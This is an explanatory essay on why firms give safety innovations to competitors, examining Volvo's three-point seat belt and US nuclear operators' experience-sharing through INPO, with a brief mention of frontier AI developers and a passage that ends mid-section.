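# Precedents of firms freely sharing safety innovations with their competitors

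## Why would a firm give a safety innovation to its competitors?

Companies sometimes give their competitors safety improvements for free. Volvo let other carmakers use its patented three-point seat belt. Operators of nuclear power stations tell one another about their mistakes, rival airlines pool their safety data, and chemical companies have joined a common safety programme called Responsible Care. Microsoft gave other online platforms PhotoDNA, a program that recognises known images of child sexual abuse. These are all examples of free sharing, because competitors can use the innovation or information without paying for it, though they may have to accept conditions such as secrecy or membership. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, must now decide whether to share methods that make those models safer.

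A firm that shares a safety innovation seems to give up an advantage over its competitors, because a safer car or airline should attract more customers. In *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, Savage shows that standard economic theory predicts two airlines on the same route will choose different levels of safety, since a difference in quality helps them avoid a price war. In practice, airlines rarely do this. They seldom mention a rival's safety record in their advertising, and comparable airlines in the same region usually have statistically indistinguishable safety records. Savage's explanation is that passengers would not notice the extra safety and so would not pay for it.

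Where buyers are that poorly informed, a firm that gives away a safety improvement loses fewer sales than the theory suggests. But it also gives up a cost advantage, because a firm with fewer accidents than its rivals pays less in damages and insurance.

### What firms share, and on what terms

In the best-known cases, firms share five kinds of thing, each of which exposes the giver to a different risk. A patented design is finished engineering that a competitor can build from the drawings, so the giver risks losing sales. Operating experience is what a firm learns from faults, near misses and accidents in running its equipment. It is usually shared as an account of one event and its causes, which means admitting the firm's own errors. Incident data are standardised records of many events. A single airline may have too few examples of a rare fault to see a pattern, so the records are most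 useful when pooled, but a plaintiff's lawyer would also want to search the pool. Management practices are ways of organising work, such as inspection routines and emergency drills. They are hard to learn from documents, so a firm that wants to share them may have to open its plants to visitors. Detection tools are of little use without the lists they check against. PhotoDNA turns an image into a hash, a short digital fingerprint, so that platforms can exchange lists of known images without sharing the images.

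The law gives firms two main ways to keep a safety innovation to themselves. A patent is an exclusive right to an invention for a limited term, in return for publishing how the invention works. A trade secret is information that has value because the firm keeps it hidden. The law punishes theft of the secret but does not stop a competitor from working it out independently. A patent owner can share an invention by granting a royalty-free licence, which lets others use it without paying. The owner keeps the patent and can attach conditions to the licence. A firm that shares a trade secret has less control, because it cannot take back what a competitor has learned.

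Firms that share an innovation freely may still restrict who gets it or how it is used. *Profiting from voluntary information spillovers* (Harhoff, Henkel and von Hippel, 2003) reserves the term "free revealing" for cases in which the innovator gives up all intellectual property rights and every interested party gets access. It relaxes this definition for open-source software, whose best-known licence forbids anyone to build the code into closed commercial products. Much sharing is considerably more restricted. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes a centre that 19 American technology companies announced in January 2001 to exchange information about computer attacks, and which passes its analysis to its members.

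Membership rules of this sort are partly a defence against free-riding, which means benefiting from others' contributions without making any. In some industries, a regulator, insurer or customer can also punish firms that ignore the voluntary arrangement.

### When sharing pays

A firm that cares only about its profits gains by sharing a safety innovation with a competitor when

s × L × Δp + b > m + c

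Here Δp is the fall in the competitor's probability of an accident once it adopts the innovation, L is the total loss from such an accident, and s is the share of that loss that spills over to the sharing firm through lost public trust, new rules or shared insurance. The term b stands for side benefits such as a better brand, favours in return and influence over technical standards. On the other side, m is the competitive margin that the firm gives up, and c is the cost and legal risk of sharing. All the terms have to cover the same period. If there are several competitors, the firm adds up the effects over each one that would adopt the innovation.

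In a hypothetical case, an accident at a competitor would cost $10 billion in total, and the firm that holds the innovation would bear a fifth of that (s = 0.2). The innovation would cut the competitor's chance of an accident by one percentage point (Δp = 0.01), so sharing it would save the firm 0.2 × $10 billion × 0.01, or $20 million on average. If there are no side benefits and m and c total $15 million, the firm shares and gains $5 million. If s were only 0.1, the saving would fall to $10 million and the firm would keep the innovation to itself. The firm would break even at s = 0.15.

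Withholding the innovation saves the firm a net cost of $5 million but leaves everybody else worse off, because sharing it would have prevented an expected $100 million of losses (L × Δp). Economists would expect too little safety research for the same reason. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which discusses insurance for AI developers, lists underinvestment in up-front safety research, particularly research with large benefits for other firms, among the market failures that insurers could help to correct. Car insurers, for example, jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates vehicles for crashworthiness. An insurer with customers across a whole industry effectively has a much larger s than any one manufacturer.

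Some evidence on the size of s comes from Volkswagen's 2015 emissions scandal. *Firms and Collective Reputation* (Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2019) estimated that the scandal cut the other German carmakers' annual American sales by 34.6% and lowered buyers' valuations of those carmakers' vehicles by an average of $2,057. The scandal was a fraud and not an accident, so the estimate mostly shows that spillover harm can be very large.

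An airline's crash can hurt its competitors as well as help them. In *The Competitive Impact of Air Crashes*, Bosch, Eckard and Singal (1998) studied the share prices of airlines that had not crashed and found that some passengers switch to the crashed airline's direct competitors, but that a crash also does more general harm to other airlines. Which effect is larger seems to depend on the scale of the disaster. In *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013) found that rivals' shares fell after large disasters and rose after crashes with few deaths. This suggests that an airline has a selfish reason to help its competitors avoid the worst accidents, but less reason to help them avoid small ones.

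In the extreme case, one firm's disaster ruins the whole industry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models competing AI developers in this situation. In the model, a catastrophe at any one laboratory destroys every laboratory's stake, but each laboratory still bears only part of the hazard that its own speed adds.

The term c is harder to quantify. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* identifies two legal risks that deter firms from sharing: breaking privacy law and breaking antitrust law, which prohibits agreements between competitors that reduce competition. Firms also risk leaks. Gal-Or and Ghose report that a security company, Next Generation Software Services, cut its ties with CERT, a government-sponsored reporting centre, in 2003. The company had reported software flaws to CERT and complained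 that CERT had passed the information to third parties, including potential competitors.

### What economists have learned from firms that share

Economists have studied the free sharing of innovations since 1983, when Robert Allen described nineteenth-century ironmakers in Cleveland, in the north of England, who published the designs and performance of their furnaces for competitors to read. Most of this research concerns ordinary commercial know-how, which firms have less reason to share than knowledge that prevents accidents. If firms give away even knowledge that only cuts costs, then m must often be smaller than it looks.

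One reason is that firms usually can't keep an innovation secret for long. *Why Users Often Freely Reveal Their Innovations* (von Hippel, 2005) cites a study of 100 American firms in which the detailed workings of a new product or process generally leaked out within about a year. In a survey of 650 research executives across 130 industries, all except those in chemicals and pharmaceuticals judged patents relatively ineffective. Many firms must therefore choose between giving an innovation away now and losing it a little later, so by sharing it they give up only a short head start.

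A firm can also gain more by trading its knowledge than by keeping it secret. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel minimills, small plants that melt scrap. Ten of the firms routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals, and some trained a competitor's workers for free. (The eleventh, Quanex, was in the sample because other firms had named it as the exception.) The managers insisted that this was trade, and that they shared know-how only with people who could help them in return.

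Suppose a firm earns R from a piece of know-how that its trading partner also has, and an extra ΔR if it keeps the piece exclusive. Two firms with one piece each earn 2R apiece if they swap and R + ΔR apiece if they do not, so swapping is better when R is greater than ΔR. In any single exchange, however, a firm earns the most, 2R + ΔR, by taking its partner's know-how and giving nothing, which leaves the partner with R. Both sides reciprocate only because they expect further exchanges. The balance between R and ΔR can also shift quickly. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they helped colleagues at rival firms freely in normal times, stopped when a big government contract was coming up, and started again after the award. Von Hippel treats safety hazards as a separate case, and suggests that chemical companies may gain competitively when information about a hazard such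 as dioxin, a toxic compound, spreads widely.

*Diffusing New Technology without Dissipating Rents* (Bessen and Nuvolari, 2017) gives a different reason why m can be close to zero. While an old technology still supplies much of the market, its high costs keep the price up, and firms with the new technology profit from their lower costs. Sharing what they know with a rival does not reduce that profit, because neither firm can yet expand fast enough to bring the price down. Power weaving, Bessemer steel and the steam engines that drained Cornish mines all went through a period like this. But the version published in 2019 adds that the sharing largely stopped once the new technology had driven out the old. Firms in a young industry may share simply because they are not yet competing with each other for customers.

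Side benefits can also lead a firm to share an innovation. IBM was the first company to make semiconductors with copper connections instead of aluminium ones. It waited until it had a lead, then disclosed more and more of the process to rivals and equipment makers. Harhoff and colleagues explain that IBM needed specialised machinery, which suppliers would build only if they could sell it to the whole industry. IBM also wanted its approach to become the standard.

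Their formal model generalises the story. One of two competing firms has an innovation, and if it reveals the design, a manufacturer improves it and sells the result to both. Let α measure how far one firm's gain is the other's loss, and γ how useful the innovation is to the rival compared with its inventor, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the improved version is worth twice as much to the innovator as the home-made one, and adopting it costs a quarter of the home-made version's value. The innovator then gains from revealing the design if α × γ is below 0.375. The rival must also want the product, which requires γ above 0.25. So even all-out competitors (α = 1) may share an innovation if it is tailored to the inventor's own needs, with γ between 0.25 and 0.375.

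A seat belt is about as useful in one make of car as in another, so γ is near 1. By this model alone, only weak competitors would share it. But the model leaves out accidents, and spillover harm is the obvious candidate for the missing factor.

Economists disagree about whether fierce competition discourages sharing. It does in the model of Harhoff and colleagues, where part of the rival's gain is the sharer's loss. Gal-Or and Ghose reach the opposite result for computer security, finding that sharing is more valuable to firms whose products are closer substitutes. In their model, sharing raises demand for the products and reduces price competition between the two firms. Which result applies to an industry depends largely on whether its customers notice when the industry as a whole becomes safer, and Savage's work on airline passengers suggests that they often do not.

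An exchange may fail even when every firm would gain from it. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that can each reach a given level of security at lower cost by pooling what they know. Each does better still if it receives the other's information without sharing its own, so without some further incentive both hold back and security suffers. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) cites earlier models in which firms share nothing at all if nobody audits them or rewards them for contributing. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a data pool needs such incentives in a way that a single gift of a patent does not, because the pool requires fresh contributions every month.

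The decision rule also leaves out moral, legal and professional reasons for sharing. Some managers share because they think it wrong to let strangers die to protect a profit margin. Laws and courts can compel disclosure whether or not it is profitable. The person who decides is often an engineer, who follows professional norms as well as the employer's interests. One minimill that von Hippel studied had earned an extra $140 a ton from a minor rolling technique that it kept to itself for several years. Its production staff then explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

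## What did Volvo give away with the three-point seat belt, and what did it cost the company?

Volvo's three-point seat belt is probably the most famous safety design that a company has given to its competitors. In 1958, Volvo hired Nils Bohlin, a Swedish engineer who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, and it began fitting his belt as standard the next year. The terms on which Volvo shared the design are not well documented, although the engineering is.

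### How the belt works

Most car belts of the 1950s had a single strap. A lap belt holds the hips but lets the head and chest swing forward. Lemelson-MIT's short biography *Nils Bohlin* adds that the buckle lay over the stomach and could injure internal organs in a fast crash. The usual Swedish belt ran diagonally across the chest instead. In *Refinements of Restraint System Design*, Bohlin (1981) recalled that Volvo's accident investigators found that this belt did not reliably keep people in the car when a door flew open, and that it let them slide forward underneath it (submarining).

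Bohlin explained in his patent, *Safety belt*, that existing combinations of chest and hip straps put much of the load on the backrest, which could bend forward or tear the seat from its fastenings, and that they also compressed the spine. He therefore attached the belt to the car's body at three points, one behind the shoulder and one on the floor at each side of the seat. The strap runs from the shoulder across the chest to a buckle beside the opposite hip, then back across the hips to the other floor anchor, forming a V with its point at the buckle.

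The position of the buckle matters most. In Volvo's belt, the buckle sits low and does not move, so it keeps the lap strap on the pelvis while the chest strap presses on the ribcage. Bohlin (1977), in *Fifteen Years with the Three-Point Safety Belt*, called the pelvis and ribcage the strongest parts of the body. In a Y-type belt, the buckle hangs on a short strap of its own, so in a crash the chest strap can pull it upwards and drag the lap strap into the soft abdomen.

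### What the patent covered

Bohlin applied for a patent in Sweden in August 1958 and in the United States in August 1959. The United States granted patent number 3,043,625 in July 1962, with two claims. The first covers a car with the three anchors, in which the chest and hip straps form a continuous sling that the wearer can detach from one of the floor anchors. The second adds that the sling is a single length of strap that slides through the buckle fitting.

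Bohlin could not have claimed the three-point belt in general. A Frenchman, Gustave-Désiré Leveau, had patented a harness with lap and chest straps in 1903. Bohlin's American patent cites six earlier belts and harnesses, including the Griswold belt of 1955, a Y-type. In Sweden, the company Ottosson, later Klippan, applied for a patent on another Y-type in 1957. The Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* says the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new, because another three-point belt already existed.

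Before Volvo gave away its own safety research, it had also benefited a good deal from that of Vattenfall, Sweden's state power company. Vattenfall started work on belts because its staff were having so many car accidents. According to Vattenfall, carmakers at first showed little interest because they thought belts would frighten motorists. Two of its engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then developed the diagonal belt themselves. Bohlin credited their work as the base for later Swedish belts. *The seat belt* (Andréasson and Bäckström, 2000) goes further and includes a three-point construction in Vattenfall's research. Vattenfall ended the project in 1959 and left the industry to carry on.

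### Did Volvo waive the patent?

For the belt's fiftieth anniversary, Volvo (2009) described an "open patent" that let anyone use the design for free. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, quotes another Volvo text from that year saying the company made the patent available to all carmakers immediately. Lemelson-MIT places the decision around 1963, when all Volvos had front belts. Both dates could be right, though this is only a guess. Volvo could promise in 1959 not to charge its competitors, but it had no American patent to license until 1962, and it launched the belt in the United States in 1963.

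Neither Volvo's anniversary release nor Lemelson-MIT's biography cites a licence, letter or announcement from the time. The patent record shows no waiver either, although Volvo could have granted one without recording it there. More surprisingly, Bohlin's histories of 1977 and 1981 both describe other manufacturers adopting Volvo's layout without mentioning a free patent. Volvo's *Acclaim and Awards for Bohlin's Belt* (1999), which lists his honours at length, doesn't mention one either. The usual explanation of the company's motive is that the belt was worth more as a free lifesaver than as a source of profit. This is often presented as a quotation from 1959, but Truth or Fiction traced the wording to a 2013 article on a British motoring website.

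Volvo probably let competitors use the belt without paying. The company has said so repeatedly, other manufacturers did adopt the layout, and histories of Bohlin mention no royalties or lawsuits. But there is only weak evidence that Volvo formally waived its patent rights in 1959. The difference would have mattered to competitors, because a company that merely chooses not to enforce its patent can change its mind.

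### The accident study of 1967

Volvo also gave away evidence that the belt worked, and this is much better documented. *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases* (Bohlin, 1967) examined accidents involving 37,511 front-seat occupants, mainly in two car models. Volvo could collect so many cases because of its guarantee. *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, Bohlin and colleagues, 1973) explains that an investigation began when an owner brought a damaged car to the dealer for repair under the guarantee, and that the 1967 study used the same kind of case.

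People not wearing belts died at all speeds, while no belt wearer died in an accident below 60 mph. Popular accounts often exaggerate this. For example, SlashGear's *Why Volvo Gave Away The Use Of Their Most Valuable Invention* states that all 37,511 people wore belts and none died, but people used only 26% of the belts on average. A New Zealand newspaper article, The Press' *Value of Belts* (1968), reports 51 deaths, including three belt wearers whose belts seem to have been too loose.

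These numbers imply that belt wearers died roughly a fifth as often as other people. The estimate is crude because it rests on three deaths and because people who chose to buckle up may also have driven more carefully.

Sources report the study's main result differently. The published abstract gives a reduction in injuries of between 0 and 90%, depending on the speed and the type of injury, but The Press quotes a range of 40 to 90% from the report. Lemelson-MIT gives "as much as 75 percent". Ten years later, Bohlin himself summarized the reduction as more than 50% at lower speeds and about 50% at higher ones. By then he also had data from 1974 to 1976, which covered more severe crashes and counted even scratches as injuries. In that data, the belt cut the frequency of all injuries by 24% and of serious or fatal ones by 68%.

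The claim that the belt has saved a million lives is Volvo's own estimate, not a finding of the study. In a footnote to its 2009 release, the company said it based the estimate on general and in-house statistics and conceded that no coordinated global figures exist. Ten years earlier, it had put the total at several hundred thousand. Volvo Cars' *A heritage of safety innovations* now attributes the million lives to the patent waiver. That would be true only if no other carmaker would have fitted an effective belt without the waiver.

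### How competitors came to fit the belt

Bohlin recalled that the three-point belt was almost confined to Volvos in Sweden until the mid-1960s, whereas Volvo Cars' *Debunking 7 myths around safety belts* says it could "very soon" be found in virtually every car. Belts in general caught on quickly in Sweden, and by 1962 more than 60% of cars there had some kind of belt in the front, but most cars other than Volvos had the diagonal belt. Several belt makers then moved to the Y-type, which was easier to install and market. Klippan, which also supplied Saab, switched to Volvo's layout only in 1964.

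Competitors could probably have used the better design for free during these years, but most did not want it, and it took regulation to change that. In 1966 Sweden issued rules that in practice excluded the Y-type belt and barred the diagonal belt from seats next to a door. Bohlin said the rules largely adopted Volvo's approach. Sweden then required three-point belts in the front seats from the 1969 model year, ten years after Volvo had made them standard. Germany did not require belts in new cars until 1974, according to *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, an account by the German patent office (DPMA).

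The United States required belts in new cars from the 1968 model year. Lemelson-MIT says the rule required three-point belts, but Bohlin wrote only of an "upper torso restraint", which a manufacturer could presumably also have provided with a separate shoulder strap. He believed that his 1967 study played a decisive part in keeping that requirement, and in Australia's decision to make people wear belts. He was judging his own study, but if he was right, the accident data did more than the free patent to get belts into competitors' cars.

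Some drivers also didn't wear belts until the law required it or they faced fines. About 70% of people in the front seats of recent Volvos wore their belts just before Sweden made it compulsory in 1975, and about 95% did afterwards. Germany made belts compulsory in 1976 but did not fine people for not wearing them until 1984, when use rose from around 60% to over 90%.

The free patent may still have helped regulators. A government that makes a patented design compulsory gives the patent's owner a captive market, and competitors are likely to object. Volvo removed that objection by letting them use its design for free. SawStop, an American maker of table saws, later chose not to give its patents away.

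### Why Volvo shared it, and at what cost

Spillover harm does not seem to have influenced Volvo's decision much, since a death in a competitor's car did Volvo almost no harm. This means s, the spillover term in the decision rule, was close to zero, so the company either gave up very little, gained some other benefit from sharing, or acted on principle.

Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, seems to have believed in seat belts. Stig Lindgren, a surgeon he knew who advised Vattenfall on vehicle safety, had suggested the idea to him, and Bohlin wrote that Engellau promoted the work personally. Volvo kept paying to fit the belt in every car even though, as late as 1966, fewer than a third of front-seat occupants wore it. This is good evidence that Engellau believed in fitting belts, but weaker evidence of why he released the patent, because none of these histories gives his reasons.

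He also had a commercial reason to care about safety. According to Volvo's 1999 release, he understood the importance of giving the company a distinct profile and found it natural to stress safety. But a company that gives away a patent to improve its image would normally tell people about it, and Bohlin did not mention the gift even when he praised Volvo's record at conferences of safety experts. The story has since been excellent publicity, but that does not show that publicity was the motive. Volvo may have had a more immediate reason to want belts in other cars, because if carmakers were right that belts made driving look dangerous, having them only in Volvos would have made Volvos look dangerous.

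Volvo's small size is a less convincing explanation. A small carmaker loses few sales when competitors copy a feature that most buyers ignore, but it also has the most to gain from charging them a royalty, because they build nearly all the cars.

The weakness of the patent explains more. Bohlin's claims were narrow, and most competitors avoided them by making a diagonal or Y-type belt. Anyone who copied the V layout could have cited the earlier belts against the patent in court. Enforcing it in the early 1960s would have brought Volvo little money and might have put manufacturers off the safer design. The patent was potentially worth much more after 1966, because Swedish law had ruled out the main alternatives. American patents at the time lasted 17 years from grant, so any large sacrifice would have come between 1966 and 1979. None of the accounts gives a figure for it.

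It seems most likely that Volvo gave up something of little immediate value, under a president who wanted belts to spread and wanted his company to stand for safety. Volvo did not lose its lead by doing so. It kept making the belt more comfortable and added a reminder to fasten it. In a 1978 American survey, 44.6% of Volvo drivers were wearing belts, compared with 18.5% of motorists in all cars that had them.

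### The crash research that Volvo released in 2019

In 2019 Volvo made a similar gift, which is much easier to check, by opening a free digital library of its safety research. The library is called E.V.A. (Equal Vehicles for All), and Volvo opened it partly to help other carmakers protect women as well as men. The research draws on the company's investigations of real accidents, which Volvo says have covered more than 50,000 cars and 80,000 occupants since the 1970s.

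Volvo Cars' *The E.V.A initiative* publicly lists papers the company has shared, dating from 1973 to 2023, on subjects such as whiplash, child seats and the differences between male and female bodies in a crash. It includes Bohlin's histories of the belt but not his 1967 study. Most of the papers had already appeared at conferences or in journals, so Volvo gave up little by collecting them in one place. The library contains Volvo's findings but not the underlying accident records, so competitors cannot run their own analysis of the crashes. Some of the papers describe products, including the seat Volvo introduced in 1998 to reduce whiplash, but publishing them does not license any patents on those products.

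## How do nuclear plant operators share their mistakes, and why has it lasted?

Volvo gave away a single design, and accidents in other companies' cars did it almost no harm. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, have told one another about their faults and errors for more than four decades, and each could lose a great deal from an accident at another operator's plant. US operators began sharing this information systematically after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which a warning from another plant might have prevented.

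### The warning that did not reach Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the cooling system of the plant's second reactor opened to release excess pressure and stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room seemed to show that the valve had closed, but it showed only that a signal had gone out to close it. The operators misunderstood what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The accident had very minor effects on public health, but it was the worst at an American commercial nuclear plant.

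Something very similar had happened 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor came from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, then the shift supervisor, describes how the steam generators lost their water supply, the pressure rose, and the relief valve opened and stayed open. His crew recovered before the reactor suffered any damage.

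According to the Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, and the manufacturer had not told its customers. One of its senior engineers asked for clearer instructions to operators 13 months before the accident, but the warning "fell between the cracks". An engineer at another utility, the Tennessee Valley Authority, raised a similar concern in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and never passed the concern on.

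Three Mile Island was also badly prepared to learn from other plants. Analysts with no nuclear background screened the reports that did arrive, and a report could take months to reach the right person and months more to be read. The training department held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. Better reporting by the manufacturer might therefore have achieved little unless somebody also checked that plants acted on what they received.

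The Kemeny Commission recommended that the industry set and police its own standards, and that it collect and analyse operating experience from every plant. It suggested that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities were already setting up, could do this. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979 (Lochbaum, 2016, *Nuclear (Information) Power*).

### How one plant's mistake reaches the others

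INPO is a non-profit company in Atlanta, and every company that operates a commercial nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) is the fullest public description of its work. At that time, it had 27 members and a budget of $81.6 million, so an average member paid around $3 million a year. Members share their operating experience with each other for free, but they pay for INPO to handle it as a neutral intermediary. They agree to use the information to improve their plants but not to gain a commercial advantage, and to try to keep INPO's documents out of lawsuits. They keep their costs and plans for selling power private.

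At one plant, workers found scoring on a cylinder of an emergency diesel generator, which supplies electricity to safety equipment when the grid fails. The damage could have stopped the generator from working. A plant usually reports an event like this within 50 days, and if the event is urgent, it can alert all the other plants at once through an electronic network. Each American plant sent INPO some 30 to 40 reports a year, which came to more than 2,000 a year across all the plants.

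INPO's analysts then screen each report, judge how serious the event was and ask whether it could happen elsewhere. If it could, they send out a notification or a fuller account. The most important lessons go into a Significant Operating Experience Report, with recommendations for all plants that members must evaluate and take appropriate action on. At each plant's next evaluation, usually within about two years, INPO's team checks whether the action worked. During one of these checks, a team found a transformer fault that would probably have led to a catastrophic failure. In the case of the diesel generator, other plants inspected their own machines before any broke down.

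INPO also pools records of equipment failures. Lochbaum, who worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group often critical of the nuclear industry, says researchers at Idaho National Laboratory used ten years of these records to study why diesel generators fail to start. No single plant would have had enough failures for such a study. But he also points out that very few reports describe a new problem. Most repeat problems from earlier reports, which suggests that plants often forget a lesson or undo an old repair when they make a new one.

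### Inspection by colleagues

INPO's plant evaluations are much more intrusive than an exchange of reports. A team of 15 to 20 people, including staff from other utilities, examines how a plant runs, maintains its equipment and trains its workers. The team also watches operators respond to simulated emergencies. In 2006, utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments such as these. The visiting staff can also take the host's better methods back to their own plants.

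At the end of the visit, INPO privately gives the utility's chief executive a score for the plant, from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety). The practice grew out of a 1983 workshop for chief executives, for which INPO had prepared indicators for each plant, including an assessment of its overall performance. The score goes to the one person who can give the plant more money or replace its managers. It also shows them how the plant compares with the industry's best standards, and most chief executives would dislike getting a 4 from their colleagues.

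A bad score can also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the utilities' collective insurer, reads INPO's evaluations at the institute's office. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the insurer considers the score when it sets a plant's costs. If a utility ignores INPO, the institute can go to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO said in 2007 that it had never needed to suspend anyone, but that suspension would make insurance harder to get. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no comparable system for much of its history.

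The main objection to this system is its secrecy. Lochbaum praises the exchange of operating experience but complains that he could not cite a single INPO report on it. People who live near a plant cannot find out its score, and outside researchers have little chance to check INPO's account of its own success. But operators would probably admit much less if journalists and plaintiffs' lawyers could read their reports. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, has some access. INPO encourages plants to let the NRC read their evaluations on site, shares its equipment data with the NRC, and must ensure that the NRC learns of any fault the law requires a plant to report.

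Operators abroad founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989 after the Chernobyl disaster. WANO uses the same electronic network as INPO, and about once every six years a WANO team goes to each American plant in place of INPO's.

### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, gives the best-known explanation for why operators accept all this. After Three Mile Island, the utilities realised that a serious accident at any plant could ruin all of them, so each had a stake in how the others behaved. Rees calls the result "communitarian regulation", in which an industry develops its own morality and its members put pressure on those who fall short. INPO gives a similar account of its origins, saying that the utilities supported it because each one's actions affect all the others.

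In the decision rule, s is very large for nuclear operators, and the effect it measures can cross borders. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, notes that the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan halted a revival of nuclear power that many people had expected in the United States, and spurred Germany to close its plants.

American law also ties operators together directly through their finances. Under the Price-Anderson Act, each operator buys a first layer of liability insurance. If an accident causes more damage than that covers, every operator has to contribute towards the rest, up to a fixed amount for each of its reactors. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) puts the total cover the act then required at about $660 million.

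Jack Devanney, a blogger who wants insurers to take over regulating nuclear power, calls this a "suicide pact" and says it is why the utilities created INPO so quickly. The levy alone seems too small to explain that. In 1979 an operator owed at most $5 million per reactor for another plant's accident, although Congress has since raised the limit to well over $100 million. Lost public trust and expensive new rules were probably bigger threats.

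INPO gives weak plants priority when it allocates help, and in 2006 it made 289 assistance visits with 327 people from other plants. This fits Rees's argument well, since firms that wanted their competitors to fail would not send staff to help the weakest ones. But sharing may also benefit operators more directly. A plant that shares its experience gets thousands of other reports in return, and avoiding even a simple emergency shutdown saves roughly $10 million, according to an INPO executive whom Camacho interviewed. These savings would give operators a reason to swap lessons, much as von Hippel's steelmakers swapped know-how, even if accidents at other plants did them no harm.

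### What happened when peer pressure failed

INPO cannot order a plant to close. Its limits became obvious at Peach Bottom, the Philadelphia Electric Company's two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania. *Peach Bottom Chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, quotes a letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, sent to the company's chairman in January 1986. Pate called the standards at the plant "unacceptably low". INPO had found 431 shortfalls, 141 of them in staff performance, and Pate predicted that nothing would improve until the chairman acted.

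That June, the NRC fined the company $200,000 after the plant's operators made repeated mistakes. On 31 March 1987, it ordered the company to shut down both reactors because operators in the control room had not been paying attention to their duties, and managers had failed to identify and correct the problem (NRC, *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart*, 1988). According to Three Mile Island Alert, Pate told the company that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. In January 1988 he sent another letter about its "serious performance problems". Philadelphia Electric forwarded this one to the NRC, and Austin (1988) remarked in the covering letter that it raised no new substantive issues.

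INPO had therefore identified the trouble at least 14 months before the shutdown, but its private warnings did not fix it. This case may make peer pressure look less effective than it is, because its successes rarely become public. World Nuclear News reports that in its first 15 years INPO persuaded some companies to close plants temporarily, or delay starting them, until they had fixed specific safety problems. Those companies also knew that the NRC could force them to close their plants if they refused.

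Davis-Besse had a worse failure in 2002, when workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a deep hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. According to INPO's own history, American plants had had notable leaks of this kind since the early 1980s, but neither the shared experience nor the regular evaluations had stopped the corrosion. The regulator, the NRC, did no better. It had let the plant put off an inspection even though, according to the campaign group NIRS, the NRC's own estimates could not rule out an unacceptable level of risk.

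The response was much faster than in 1977. INPO issued a report on the case the same year, recommending among other things that plants discuss it with every manager and supervisor. Its teams then checked what each American plant had done. In 2003, INPO also began special visits to look for this type of corrosion. Its system seems better at keeping other plants from repeating a mistake than at noticing that a particular plant has ignored an old lesson.

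Japan shows what can happen when a country's regulator is weak. Its operators belonged to WANO, but the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) concluded that the plant's owner, TEPCO, and its regulators had a deficient safety culture. The regulator was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and it let operators apply some rules voluntarily. TEPCO admitted to falsifying reports in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, and a company that deceives its regulator may not be candid with its peers.

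### How much safer did the plants become?

American nuclear plants improved enormously after 1979. The figures below come from INPO's 2007 report.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 63% at a typical plant | Median above 91% |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 | None at most plants |
| Workers' collective radiation dose | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |
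| Rate of industrial accidents | High | Lower by a factor of 7 |

In 2010, INPO's leaders gave slightly different numbers to the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. They said that plants used to have about seven automatic shutdowns a year and that radiation exposure had fallen by a factor of six. The spill led the offshore oil industry to set up an organization modeled on INPO.

These figures do not show how much of the improvement INPO caused. All American operators joined, so there are no similar plants outside INPO to compare them with. The NRC also changed after Three Mile Island and began to circulate more operating experience, and utilities replaced troublesome parts, including steam generators. Devanney thinks INPO is far more effective than the NRC, but still attributes much of the rise in capacity factors during the 1980s to growing demand for electricity, which used up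 utilities' excess capacity. Camacho mentions a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effect and found fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. The study supports INPO's case, but a model cannot replace a comparison with similar plants outside INPO.

Capacity factor also mainly measures how well a plant makes money. It often rises with safety, because a plant in good condition needs fewer shutdowns, but an owner can raise it for a while by putting off repairs. Shutdowns and radiation doses are better measures of safety. None of these directly measures the risk of a meltdown, and meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate that risk from a few decades of records at around a hundred reactors.

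### Did sharing survive competition?

For INPO's first two decades, its members were not really sharing with competitors, because most were local monopolies with state-regulated prices. A utility in Ohio could not take customers from one in Pennsylvania, so it gave up almost no competitive margin (m) by helping it.

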